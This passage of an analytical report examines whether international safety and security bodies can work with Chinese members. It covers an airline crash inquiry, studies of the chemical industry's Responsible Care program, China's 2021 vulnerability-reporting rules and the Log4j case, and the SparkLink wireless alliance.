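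This is strong evidence that someone in the cockpit deliberately shut off the engines, but it does not establish who did it or why. Movements of the control wheel suggested a struggle, but an expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the evidence for one was not conclusive. The cockpit voice recording might settle the question, but the NTSB did not release it. That isn't suspicious in itself, because Annex 13 normally protects such recordings. A final report could still describe the relevant parts, but China had not published one four years after the crash.

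Missing the 12-month target did not necessarily break the treaty rules, because the target applies only "if possible". The duty to publish a statement every year is stricter. Many other countries also fall behind. Only 58% of accidents between 2019 and 2023 had led to a final report by late 2025, according to IATA figures in Payload Asia (2025).

IATA could do very little about this, because it can't publish a government's report or punish a government for withholding one. China Eastern was still a voting member in 2025, which was reasonable, since the airline does not decide what CAAC publishes. In June 2026 Xie urged governments to publish their accident reports but did not mention the flight. IATA's audits and data pool probably would not have prevented the crash either. An auditor can check whether an airline offers its pilots psychological support, but can't predict what a particular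 pilot will do.

### What governments compel and what IATA adds

Airlines and governments share safety information for different reasons, and the price of refusing varies a great deal.

| What they share | Who requires it | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | IATA and the airline alliances | The airline loses its membership |
| Flight data, with IATA | Nobody | The airline can't use the pool |
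| Flight data, with CAAC | The Chinese government | CAAC orders the airline to comply |
| Accident reports | Annex 13 | ICAO can object but can't impose a fine |

Much of the authority of IATA's audit comes from governments. ICAO wrote many of the rules behind it, and regulators on both sides of the Pacific accept the results. IATA adds a single audit, so that an American airline and a Chinese one don't have to inspect each other. The data pools are more IATA's own achievement, but fewer than half of the registered airlines take part.

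IATA could make data sharing a condition of membership, as it did with the audit in 2006, and many more airlines would then probably contribute. But unless CAAC first made clear which flight data may leave China, Chinese members might have to choose between staying in IATA and obeying Chinese law.

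## Did Responsible Care make Chinese chemical plants safer?

The main studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, don't show whether it made Chinese plants safer, because they compare American companies. The program may well have reduced accidents at American plants in its early years, but the studies disagree about how much it helped. Hundreds of Chinese companies joined in 2015 through their national industry federation, which could enroll far more companies than foreign producers had on their own. But outsiders depend on the federation to learn what those companies actually do.

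### From Canada to a global charter

Canadian chemical companies, including Dow's Canadian business, started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s after a series of accidents in several countries. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which coordinates the program worldwide, gives both 1984 and 1985 as the starting year. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people.

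Bhopal damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. As a condition of membership, companies had to follow ten principles and six codes on subjects such as process safety, pollution and emergency plans for neighbors. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide how much and by what means. King and Lenox point out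 that a company might have met this requirement by using less paper in the office.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

Responsible Care has since spread to nearly 70 economies. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Global Overview*, each national association runs its own program, but all the programs are supposed to share eight features, including guiding principles, performance indicators and a procedure for verifying what companies do. ICCA's *Responsible Care Global Overview* (2022) acknowledges that requirements can vary by region.

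ICCA grades the associations on each feature as "initiating", "developing" or "implementing". Under its *Fundamental Features Implementation Milestones* (2020), an association reaches the top grade when it has completed its plan and has the people or procedures to maintain it, even if no plant has become safer.

Companies can also sign a global charter, in which their chief executives promise to apply Responsible Care wherever the company makes or sells chemicals and to take part in national programs, according to ICCA's *Responsible Care Status Report 2018*. ICCA counts nearly 700 signatories, including more than 90 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers.

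### How the program reached China

Multinational companies were the first to promote Responsible Care in China. Their group there, the Association of International Chemical Manufacturers (AICM), says it has done so since 1988. According to the French industrial gas producer Air Liquide (2014), AICM launched a "Responsible Care Beijing Manifesto" in 2008, and its members renewed it in June 2014. ICCA made AICM an observer in its Responsible Care leadership group in 2010.

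AICM has also organized signings of the global charter. Thirty-seven member companies took part in one in Shanghai in September 2018 (AICM 2018), and nearly 30 signed in April 2024, China Daily reported. Many of these companies presumably already followed the program in their home countries, so the signings may have changed little inside their Chinese plants.

The China Petroleum and Chemical Industry Federation (CPCIF), whose members accounted for 70% of China's petroleum and chemical industry in 2015, reached the Chinese-owned companies. According to ICCA's *All Aboard*, more than 300 heads of member companies signed the Responsible Care charter in Shanghai on September 18 of that year. *Promoting Responsible Care in China*, by the German producer BASF, whose chief executive presided over the ceremony, reports that the federation handed over documents signed by more than 400 companies.

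Either number is large by the program's standards. ICCA's *Responsible Care Global Charter* (2021) listed just over 580 companies worldwide, so Chinese companies made up more than half of the list if ICCA included everyone who signed in 2015. But China has tens of thousands of chemical companies, and the signatories were probably among the larger and better-equipped ones.

Signatories are supposed to report every year on measures that include workplace safety, process safety incidents, energy and water use, and carbon dioxide emissions. They send their figures to their national association, which reports to ICCA. In October 2024, just over 30 associations, about half of those in the program, pledged to report through a new system, according to ICCA's *More than 30 National Responsible Care Associations Commit to Enhancing Safety* (2024). ICCA did not name them, so it is unclear whether CPCIF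 was one. It called the data collection "verifiable" but did not say who would verify it.

CPCIF is closer to the state than its American counterpart. It dates from 2001, when the Chinese government abolished the bureau that had supervised the industry. Its chairman, Li Yunpeng, is also the secretary of its Communist Party committee, according to PUdaily's *2025 China Petroleum & Chemical International Conference was Held* (2025). These ties could help the program, since companies may find a federation with official backing harder to ignore. They could also make the federation reluctant to publish results that embarrass officials or state-owned members. AICM also has ties to the government, through a cooperation agreement it signed with the commerce ministry's investment promotion agency, according to BCCCI's *AICM deepens China engagement amid resilient chemical demand*.

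### Pollution at American plants

American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which publishes the figures, so researchers can compare members of Responsible Care with other companies. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

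Companies in the program were dirtier than similar companies at the start. They also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, measured against the rest of their sector.

Like the airlines that seek IATA's audit, these companies chose to join, which could distort the comparison in either direction. If companies whose pollution was hardest to reduce joined to get advice, members would look bad even if the advice worked. But the program would get credit for improvements it hadn't caused if the companies that joined were already planning to clean up.

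King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time. The harmful effect was no longer statistically significant. But this test relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Their sample had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Their results also have a more favorable interpretation. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members sped up their reductions after 1990 while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it could have reduced pollution without speeding up its members' reductions.

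Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They looked for pressures that would lead a company to join but would not directly affect the plant they were studying. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, and this is part of why Dow joins Responsible Care. Dow's Louisiana plant is then in the program too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressed Dow. A change in that plant's emissions is therefore more likely to be due to the program.

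A study of 3,278 plants, using data from 1988 to 2001, estimated that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equaled nearly four years of that decline.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a company such as Dow doesn't use in Louisiana what it learns in New Jersey. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this statistically, but large companies do move good ideas between plants. The result also changed between versions of the research. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no reduction in pollution relative to a plant's size, with increases of 7% to 9% in only some of the tests. The published paper put that increase at 15.1%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version gives any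 sign that membership reduced pollution on average.

### Accidents at American plants

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%.

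That figure is probably too high. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as much. They also estimated that membership prevented 5.75 accidents involving process safety or violations of the program's codes per 100 plants. These should be only some of all accidents, yet the estimated reduction is almost twice the original estimate for all accidents. Still, membership reduced accidents under both methods, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

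A program might reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while legal emissions mostly harm other people. Managers therefore have a reason to follow good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks.

The benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Perhaps members made the easiest improvements first, or non-members caught up.

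### What outside certification added

In its first years, the American program relied on companies to assess themselves. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about one plant in ten answered all nine.

The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but the reviews did not check whether a plant was breaking the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information, according to Li and colleagues.

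In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by outside auditors. Members had to begin certification in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. Nearly 1,200 of their plants and other facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

This reform answered the main criticism of the program, and King and Lenox's research helped bring it about, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. It also let researchers test certification by comparing how members' and non-members' performance changed after 2005. If certification worked, members should have improved more than non-members.

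Researchers have not found that third-party certification under Responsible Care made plants safer. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants and found no discernible effect on average. But a 2014 draft by Li and colleagues had cited preliminary evidence that members cut pollution more after certification began.

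Certification may still have helped a little, since accidents are rare and a study can easily miss a modest improvement. But these results make it hard to argue that audits alone can fix a voluntary program. Auditors certify a company's management system, which can be in good order at a plant that still pollutes heavily.

King and Lenox had suggested a stricter system in which well-informed outsiders could also impose penalties. America's nuclear operators came closer to this, because their institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which shut down a plant in one case.

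### The explosions at Tianjin and Xiangshui

None of these studies includes a Chinese plant, but China's two best-known chemical disasters of the past decade or so give some idea of what Responsible Care would have to prevent there.

On August 12, 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, including eight who were never found. Chinese investigators concluded that nitrocellulose, a highly flammable material, had dried out, heated up and caught fire. The fire spread to other chemicals, including a large amount of ammonium nitrate. The warehouse belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, which stored and moved chemicals but did not make them.

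Responsible Care is mainly a program for manufacturers, so Ruihai was not an obvious candidate to sign the charter. The program could still have affected Ruihai indirectly, because producers could check the warehouses that hold their chemicals, much as the American codes direct them to audit their suppliers and customers. CPCIF's members signed the charter five weeks after the explosion, and ICCA's announcement did not mention the explosion.

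The explosion at Jiangsu Tianjiayi Chemical's plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, is more relevant to Responsible Care. It killed 78 people on March 21, 2019. Investigators blamed waste from the plant's own production that the company had stored illegally for years until it heated up and exploded. Government inspectors had listed 13 safety problems at the plant the year before.

It isn't clear whether Ruihai or Tianjiayi had signed the charter. If either had, its explosion would show that signing did not guarantee safety, but it would not show whether signatories had fewer explosions than other companies.

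Outside checks failed in both cases. A Chinese court convicted employees of a safety assessment firm that had helped Ruihai obtain approval with false documents, and investigators at Xiangshui found that consultants had issued false reports about Tianjiayi. Copying the American requirement for outside audits would therefore not be enough in China without some way to check the auditors.

Researchers would need accident records for individual plants from before and after 2015 to compare Chinese signatories with similar companies that did not sign. They couldn't use national totals to separate the effect of Responsible Care from that of the government, which tightened its rules after both disasters. Local officials also closed the whole chemical park at Xiangshui. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to publish as much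 as American chemical companies do.

### What the federation gained and what it couldn't check

In one day, CPCIF signed up about eight times as many companies as took part in AICM's 2018 ceremony. ICCA would have struggled to do that from abroad. CPCIF knows the companies, works in their language and has enough standing with the government that chief executives take its invitations seriously.

The drawback is that ICCA learns about Chinese plants mainly through CPCIF, which represents their owners. ICCA can grade CPCIF on whether it has a plan and a set of indicators, but unlike the nuclear operators' association, it doesn't send foreign engineers into Chinese plants. This makes membership easy to accept, because companies reveal little to their rivals and general advice on managing safety is unlikely to include much of the technology that US export rules restrict.

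Foreign customers do some of the checking that ICCA does not. Together for Sustainability is a group of chemical companies that assess their suppliers' environmental, labor and safety practices. Its members carried out 596 audits in 2024, 62% of them of Chinese suppliers, according to the group's *TfS successfully hosts 2025 supplier training event* (2025). A supplier that does badly risks losing orders, which is a more immediate threat than anything in the charter. CPCIF evidently doesn't object to these audits, since it renewed its cooperation with the group in October 2026, according to *TfS举办2026供应链可持续发展大会，与中国石化联合会续签战略合作* (2026).

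But customers only audit the companies they buy from, and a plant that sells to less demanding buyers can avoid these audits. ICCA could close part of that gap by asking CPCIF to require outside certification of every signatory. Judging by the American results, certification would probably achieve little unless a company that failed it lost something it valued, such as its customers or its license to operate.

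## Can a body share security flaws when a member's government can claim them?

Security bodies can still share flaws with Chinese members, but their other members now have good reason to wait until a fix is ready. Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days, usually long before customers are safe. Researchers have found that Chinese intelligence officials can see these reports, though nobody appears to have publicly traced a particular attack to one. In 2025 Microsoft cut back the early warnings it gave Chinese security firms. FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, had suspended Huawei in 2019, but because of American law.

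### Why a few days' notice matters

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written message lets a stranger take over a popular router. If she publishes this immediately, criminals can use it before the manufacturer has a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the manufacturer privately and publishes the details once customers can install a fix. Huawei asks people who report flaws in its products to keep them confidential until its customers have a complete solution. Google's researchers usually give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw.

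A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the manufacturer has a fix. A company that hears about one early can block suspicious messages or disconnect the affected router, but an attacker needs much the same details to break in. The danger continues after the fix comes out, because attackers compare the old and new versions of the software to find what changed, and many customers take weeks to install the update.

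Manufacturers often have to tell other companies about a security flaw before they tell the public. Before two serious processor flaws became public in January 2018, Intel told customers including Alibaba and Lenovo, but not the US government, The Wall Street Journal reported. If Intel had not told its large Chinese customers, many people who used its chips would have been unprotected.

Hackers who work for governments don't always need secret flaws. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), by the FBI and agencies from several allied countries, lists eight flaws that one group of hackers exploited. Judging by their catalog numbers, the oldest dates from 2014 and the newest from 2023. Victims could have prevented many such break-ins by updating old software.

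### FIRST's suspension of Huawei

Incident responders founded FIRST in 1990 after a computer worm spread. Its members are mostly teams that handle attacks at companies, universities and government agencies. FIRST (2026) counted 824 teams in 116 countries at the end of 2025, up from 492 teams in 92 countries when it suspended Huawei.

Huawei joined FIRST in 2010. Fierce Telecom reported that after the suspension, Huawei could no longer take part in the groups where members discuss threats in detail or use FIRST's automated system for sharing information about malware. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, said everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions on incident responders and that companies such as Huawei should be able to participate. FIRST also warned that regulation could endanger the internet's stability if it stopped security teams from cooperating, according to TechNode.

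The Wi-Fi Alliance and other technical bodies had listed Huawei again within days that spring. FIRST had a harder legal problem because much of what its members exchange is confidential and unrelated to writing standards. It planned to discuss Huawei's participation with US export officials, but in August 2020 BIS made permanent only the narrow permission covering flaws in Huawei's own equipment. One organization later requested a broader exemption for security information.

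Huawei looked for other partners. In 2021 it joined the response-team network of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, with sponsors from the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to Gulf News' *Chinese telecom giants's name was sponsored by UAE and Malaysia entities*. TF-CSIRT, an association of European response teams, considered Huawei for accreditation in 2020 and again from 2023, but did not accept it either time.

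It is unclear whether Huawei has since returned to FIRST. The directory of Trusted Introducer, TF-CSIRT's accreditation service, gives September 2, 2019, as the date Huawei's membership stopped. In March 2026, Ransomware.live's *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, a list on a website that tracks ransomware gangs, did not cite FIRST as the source for its Huawei entry. By July, the site's new version of the list, *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, did. The Trusted Introducer directory still showed Huawei as a non-member after an update on August 23. But Huawei's encryption key had expired eight days earlier, so someone may have replaced the key without checking the rest of the entry. Huawei may have returned in the spring or summer of 2026, but one third-party list isn't enough to establish that.

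In March 2026 the same website credited FIRST as the source for its entries on seven other Chinese teams, including those of Alibaba, Tencent Cloud and ZTE. Two more belonged to the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, which the US government put on the Entity List in October 2019. If the website is right, blacklisting alone doesn't keep a company out of FIRST. FIRST's lawyers may have become less cautious since 2019, or FIRST may restrict what the camera makers receive.

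### FIRST's Russian members and the decline in sharing

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its members from Russia and Belarus. One was Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company, which objected that incident responders need to cooperate across political divides. This suspension was much broader than Huawei's because it applied to members by country, whether or not the US had blacklisted them. The nuclear operators' association kept its Russian members that year, but sharing a warning about an unfixed security flaw is riskier than sharing advice on running a reactor safely, because the warning can help a hostile government attack the member who sent it.

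FIRST still wants members from every country, according to its annual report for 2025. But membership doesn't oblige a team to share what it knows with teams it doesn't trust. A January 2026 post on FIRST's website describes a recurring complaint its author heard in China: "People no longer share vulnerabilities with us." When the author repeated this at home, the usual answer was that Chinese state hackers would use the information to attack. So FIRST's membership list may make it look as if Chinese and Western teams share more with one another than they do.

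### China's 2021 rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry and the public security ministry, which runs the police, issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2021. The regulations took effect on September 1. Their provisions, apart from the statement of purpose and the start date, are as follows.

| Article | Who has to act | Main provision |
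|---|---|---|
| 2 | Product suppliers, network operators, and people who find, collect or publish flaws | The rules apply to all of them in China |
| 3 | The three agencies | Divide up supervision and share information about flaws in real time |
| 4 | Everyone | Do not use flaws to harm networks, or illegally collect, sell or publish them |
| 5 | Suppliers, operators and platforms that collect flaws | Keep a channel open for reports and keep records for at least six months |
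| 6 | Everyone | Encouragement to tell the supplier about a flaw |
| 7 | Suppliers | Report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days, fix it and warn affected users |
| 8 | Network operators | Check and fix flaws in their own systems promptly |
| 9 | People who find, collect or publish flaws | Follow limits on publication and on telling foreigners |
| 10 | Platforms that collect flaws | Register with the industry ministry |
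| 11 | Organizations that find or collect flaws | Prevent leaks |
| 12–15 | Violators | Face penalties under existing laws |

Article 7 has caused the most concern abroad. A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product has two days, or 48 hours in most English accounts, to report it to the industry ministry's platform. The report must name the product, model and version and describe the flaw's technical features, possible harm and reach. A good technical description can help a skilled attacker develop an attack faster, even though the article doesn't expressly require working attack code. The ministry's platform passes the report to a police-run notification center and to CNCERT/CC, the national response team. CNCERT/CC is one of the Chinese teams that Ransomware.live listed as members of FIRST.

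If the flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must tell that company immediately. The rules therefore don't forbid coordinated disclosure, and in this case they require part of it.

Article 9 bans publishing information about a flaw before the supplier has a fix. Someone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must consult the supplier and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the request. Publishers may not release tools made for exploiting flaws, reveal details of flaws in systems that operators are using, or exaggerate the danger. During major national events, they also need the public security ministry's consent to publish anything about flaws.

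The same article forbids giving unpublished flaws to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but can't warn a German hospital that uses Windows. One expert told Information Security Buzz that presenting an unpublished flaw at an international hacking conference would break the rule. For a body such as FIRST, this ban is as serious as Article 7, because it stops Chinese members from sharing the early warnings that other members would value most.

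Some Western accounts overstate who must report security flaws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent*, relying on a news report about the rules, says that anyone in China who finds a zero-day must notify the government. Article 7 of the rules requires suppliers to report, while Article 10 only encourages others to do so and names four government databases that accept reports. One belongs to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which researchers have identified as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

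The Record described the rules as making companies report a flaw before they fix it. In practice, the government will usually know about a flaw before a fix is released, because most fixes take weeks of work and testing. A supplier that can write a fix in an afternoon may release it right away.

### Do reported flaws reach Chinese hackers?

Chinese intelligence officials had access to unpublished flaws well before 2021. The American security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the state security ministry's database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but was unusually slow to publish some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. After Recorded Future pointed this out, the database's operators changed the publication dates of more than 260 entries to hide the delays. This is good evidence that somebody was protecting hacking operations, though the flaws were already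 public elsewhere.

The government also kept more of its researchers' discoveries at home. *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024) describes the success of Chinese teams between 2014 and 2017 at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for new flaws and passes the details to manufacturers. No Chinese team competed in March 2018, following what the digital rights group Access Now called "instructions from the state". That November a new Chinese contest, the Tianfu Cup, gave its top prize to a researcher who had found a way to take over an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaw two months later. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), American officials concluded that Chinese intelligence had already used the attack against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

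That is the clearest public example of a flaw moving from a Chinese researcher to government hackers. But the account depends on American intelligence that outsiders can't examine, and the events happened nearly three years before the reporting rules took effect.

The most detailed study of the rules is *Sleight of Hand* (2023), which Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. They traced flaw reports from the industry ministry to CNCERT/CC and then to its technical partners. The partners included a Beijing office of the state security ministry, and a security company and a university that had helped military hackers. Companies that report a flaw so that customers can fix it may therefore also be informing people whose job is to exploit flaws.

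The study established that these organizations had access, but not what they did with it. The Record overstated the finding when it wrote that the study "makes clear" that state hackers receive the flaws and exploit them.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese government hackers were using more zero-days and thought this probably reflected the first year of compulsory reporting. The timing fits that explanation, but the hackers had other sources, including their own research, and investigators may have become better at noticing zero-days. Stronger evidence would be an attack that used a flaw after a supplier had reported it to the ministry but before it was fixed, with other ways the attackers could have learned of it ruled out. Outsiders can't easily establish this because the ministry doesn't publish when it receives reports.

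The Chinese government says the rules exist to get flaws fixed quickly and prevent their misuse. It denies sponsoring attacks on foreign companies and accuses the United States of doing so. In August 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity association alleged that American intelligence had used a zero-day in Microsoft's email software to steal from a Chinese defense company for almost a year. The allegation helps explain why Chinese officials want to hear about flaws in American software early, but even if true, it doesn't show what China does with the reports it receives.

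### Why the ministry punished Alibaba Cloud over Log4j

Less than three months after the rules took effect, an Alibaba engineer found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record what happens on a server. It was one of the most dangerous flaws in years. An attacker could type a certain line of text into a login box, for example, and when Log4j recorded the text, the server would fetch and run the attacker's program.

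On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit whose volunteers maintain the software. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure. Cloudflare, an internet services company, later found signs that someone had exploited the flaw on December 1, but it saw no mass attacks before the details became public.

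On December 8 Chen wrote to Apache again. He warned that people on Chinese security forums were already discussing the flaw and asked the volunteers to hurry, according to Bloomberg. The next day somebody published working attack code, and attackers around the world began searching for vulnerable servers. Apache released its first fix at about the same time.

The industry ministry said it also learned of the flaw on December 9, from cybersecurity organizations it did not name. It met with Alibaba Cloud and other companies and issued a public warning on December 17. On December 22, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. After the suspension, the ministry would review the company's improvements and decide whether to restore the partnership.

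The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had failed to support its work by not reporting the flaw to it promptly. The ministry did not object to Chen telling Apache. Alibaba Cloud accepted the criticism the next day. It said it had not realized at first how serious the flaw was and promised to improve its reporting.

The penalty was mild. Alibaba Cloud paid no fine and could keep serving customers, although losing an official partnership may have embarrassed it with government clients. But the case suggests that officials expect more than Article 7 literally requires, since Apache, not Alibaba Cloud, supplies Log4j. The ministry could argue that the duty applied because Alibaba Cloud's own products contained Log4j, or it could expect a partner in its platform to do more than the law demands. Either way, a Chinese company that learns of a serious flaw in someone else's software would now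 be unwise to assume that it need not tell the ministry.

This makes it harder for foreign companies to trust even a well-meaning Chinese colleague. Chen did what a responsible researcher anywhere would have done, and his employer got into trouble because it had not also told the government.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft usually releases fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers then begin studying them, so in 2008 Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies the technical details in advance. An antivirus company can then prepare a filter that blocks attacks on customers who haven't installed the fix yet. Most members used to receive the details a day before release, and more trusted ones got them several days earlier. Members sign a confidentiality agreement, and companies that sell attack tools can't join.

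Microsoft admitted Chinese companies because they protect hundreds of millions of people who use Windows. It had trouble with some of them long before the 2021 rules. In 2012, after attack code for a Windows flaw leaked, it expelled Hangzhou DPTech for breaking the confidentiality agreement. In 2021, Chinese hackers began widely exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software just before the fix came out. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked details of the flaws, and Bloomberg reported that the company suspected at least two Chinese members.

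In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, at a Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Microsoft told members of the program about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Dustin Childs, whose group at the security company Trend Micro runs the contest. Microsoft's first fixes, released on July 8, were incomplete, and attackers found a way around them. By the time the company issued better fixes later that month, attackers had broken into about 400 organizations, including the agency in charge of America's nuclear weapons.

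Microsoft identified three groups of attackers based in China, two of which it linked to the Chinese government. Microsoft saw the first attempts on July 7, the same day as the last notice to members. Childs thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation. China's foreign ministry said the country opposes hacking, and it objected to accusations made without evidence.

The dates make a leak plausible but don't prove one. Someone else could have discovered the same flaws, or the attackers could have got them from Microsoft or from the contest. Even if a member did leak them, it may not have been a Chinese company, although Bloomberg counted at least a dozen in the program. The incomplete fix also caused much of the damage, because it described the problem to attackers without solving it.

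Microsoft changed the program anyway. In August 2025 it told Bloomberg that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code. They would instead get a general written description when the public fix was released. Microsoft did not say whether its investigation had found a leak.

Chinese companies could therefore stay in the program but lost its main benefit. Their customers, who may include the Chinese offices of American companies, also wait longer for protection. Microsoft's reason went somewhat beyond the text of the Chinese rules, since Article 7 doesn't clearly require an antivirus company to report a flaw in Windows, which it doesn't supply. After Log4j, though, Microsoft could hardly rely on that distinction. Its approach avoids accusing any particular company of leaking, and it would apply equally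 to a company in another country with a similar law.

### What the US government keeps secret

The American government also keeps some flaws secret so that its agencies can exploit them. This practice contributed to a global cyberattack in 2017. The National Security Agency (NSA) had used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it in March of that year, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack code. In May hackers used the code to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack.

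Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a policy the White House published that November, officials from about ten agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw the government has found or bought. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying. They have to reconsider each flaw they withhold, normally every year. But the NSA runs the process's secretariat, and agreements with contractors or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process. American intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had at first withheld. They did not reveal how many it was still withholding, so it is hard to judge how strongly the process favors disclosure.

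A Chinese member of a security body therefore has its own grounds for suspicion, especially if the body includes American agencies or their contractors. The important difference is that Chinese rules require suppliers to report flaws to the industry ministry. The American process covers flaws the government already has, but doesn't make companies report flaws in their products before they have a fix, though a company may choose to tell the NSA.

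The European Union has also made reporting compulsory. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, from September 11, 2026, manufacturers must warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This deadline is shorter than China's, but it applies only once an attack has begun, so the authorities learn much less that would be new to an attacker. Many security researchers still opposed the requirement while the law was being drafted, because any government's database of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

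## Do Chinese-founded organizations replace the Western-led ones?

Mostly they don't. Chinese companies that helped found new bodies have generally stayed in the older ones, and few Western companies have moved their work to the new bodies. SparkLink, a wireless alliance that Huawei helped start after its 2019 suspensions, is the closest to a substitute, but it matters mainly inside China. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, has governments as members, so it can't replace a body in which AI companies deal with one another.

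A Chinese-founded organization replaces an older one if users abroad adopt its product instead, or if Western companies have to join to protect their business. A long membership list isn't enough. Chinese-founded organizations also differ in who runs them. Companies write SparkLink's specifications. The World Internet Conference and the power-grid organization GEIDCO mix companies with officials or state-owned enterprises. Only governments vote in WAICO.

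### SparkLink beside Bluetooth and Wi-Fi

Huawei and other Chinese companies founded the SparkLink Alliance in September 2020, 16 months after the Wi-Fi Alliance and the Bluetooth SIG briefly restricted or dropped Huawei. SparkLink's technology has a low-energy mode that, like Bluetooth, connects small devices such as earphones and styluses. A second mode, closer to Wi-Fi, carries more data with very short delays, which suits cars and factory machines. The technology uses polar codes, the error-correction method that Huawei promoted in 3GPP.

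The alliance published its first full set of standards in 2022 and a second version in 2024. Huawei introduced the technology to consumers as NearLink in August 2023. By Huawei's own figures, NearLink used 60% less power than older short-range links and was six times as fast, with a thirtieth of the delay, though the comparison depends on which version of Bluetooth one chooses. By the time of that launch, the alliance had more than 300 members, overwhelmingly Chinese, including chipmakers, carmakers and research institutes. It isn't clear how the members share the costs, but Huawei sells most of the well-known products.

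Like other new connection standards, SparkLink works only when both devices support it. Manufacturers ship about five billion Bluetooth devices a year. An iPhone owner can use Huawei earphones only through Bluetooth, so Huawei's NearLink products support Bluetooth as well. Huawei would lose customers if it removed Bluetooth, while a company that designs its own chips can add SparkLink at fairly little cost.

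In 2003 China tried to establish its own standard for Wi-Fi security. The government announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use a Chinese method called WAPI, and foreign manufacturers would have had to get the details from a small group of Chinese companies. The US government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. Phone makers, including Apple, later added WAPI to models for the Chinese market, but they kept the ordinary Wi-Fi security too, and WAPI had little effect outside China.

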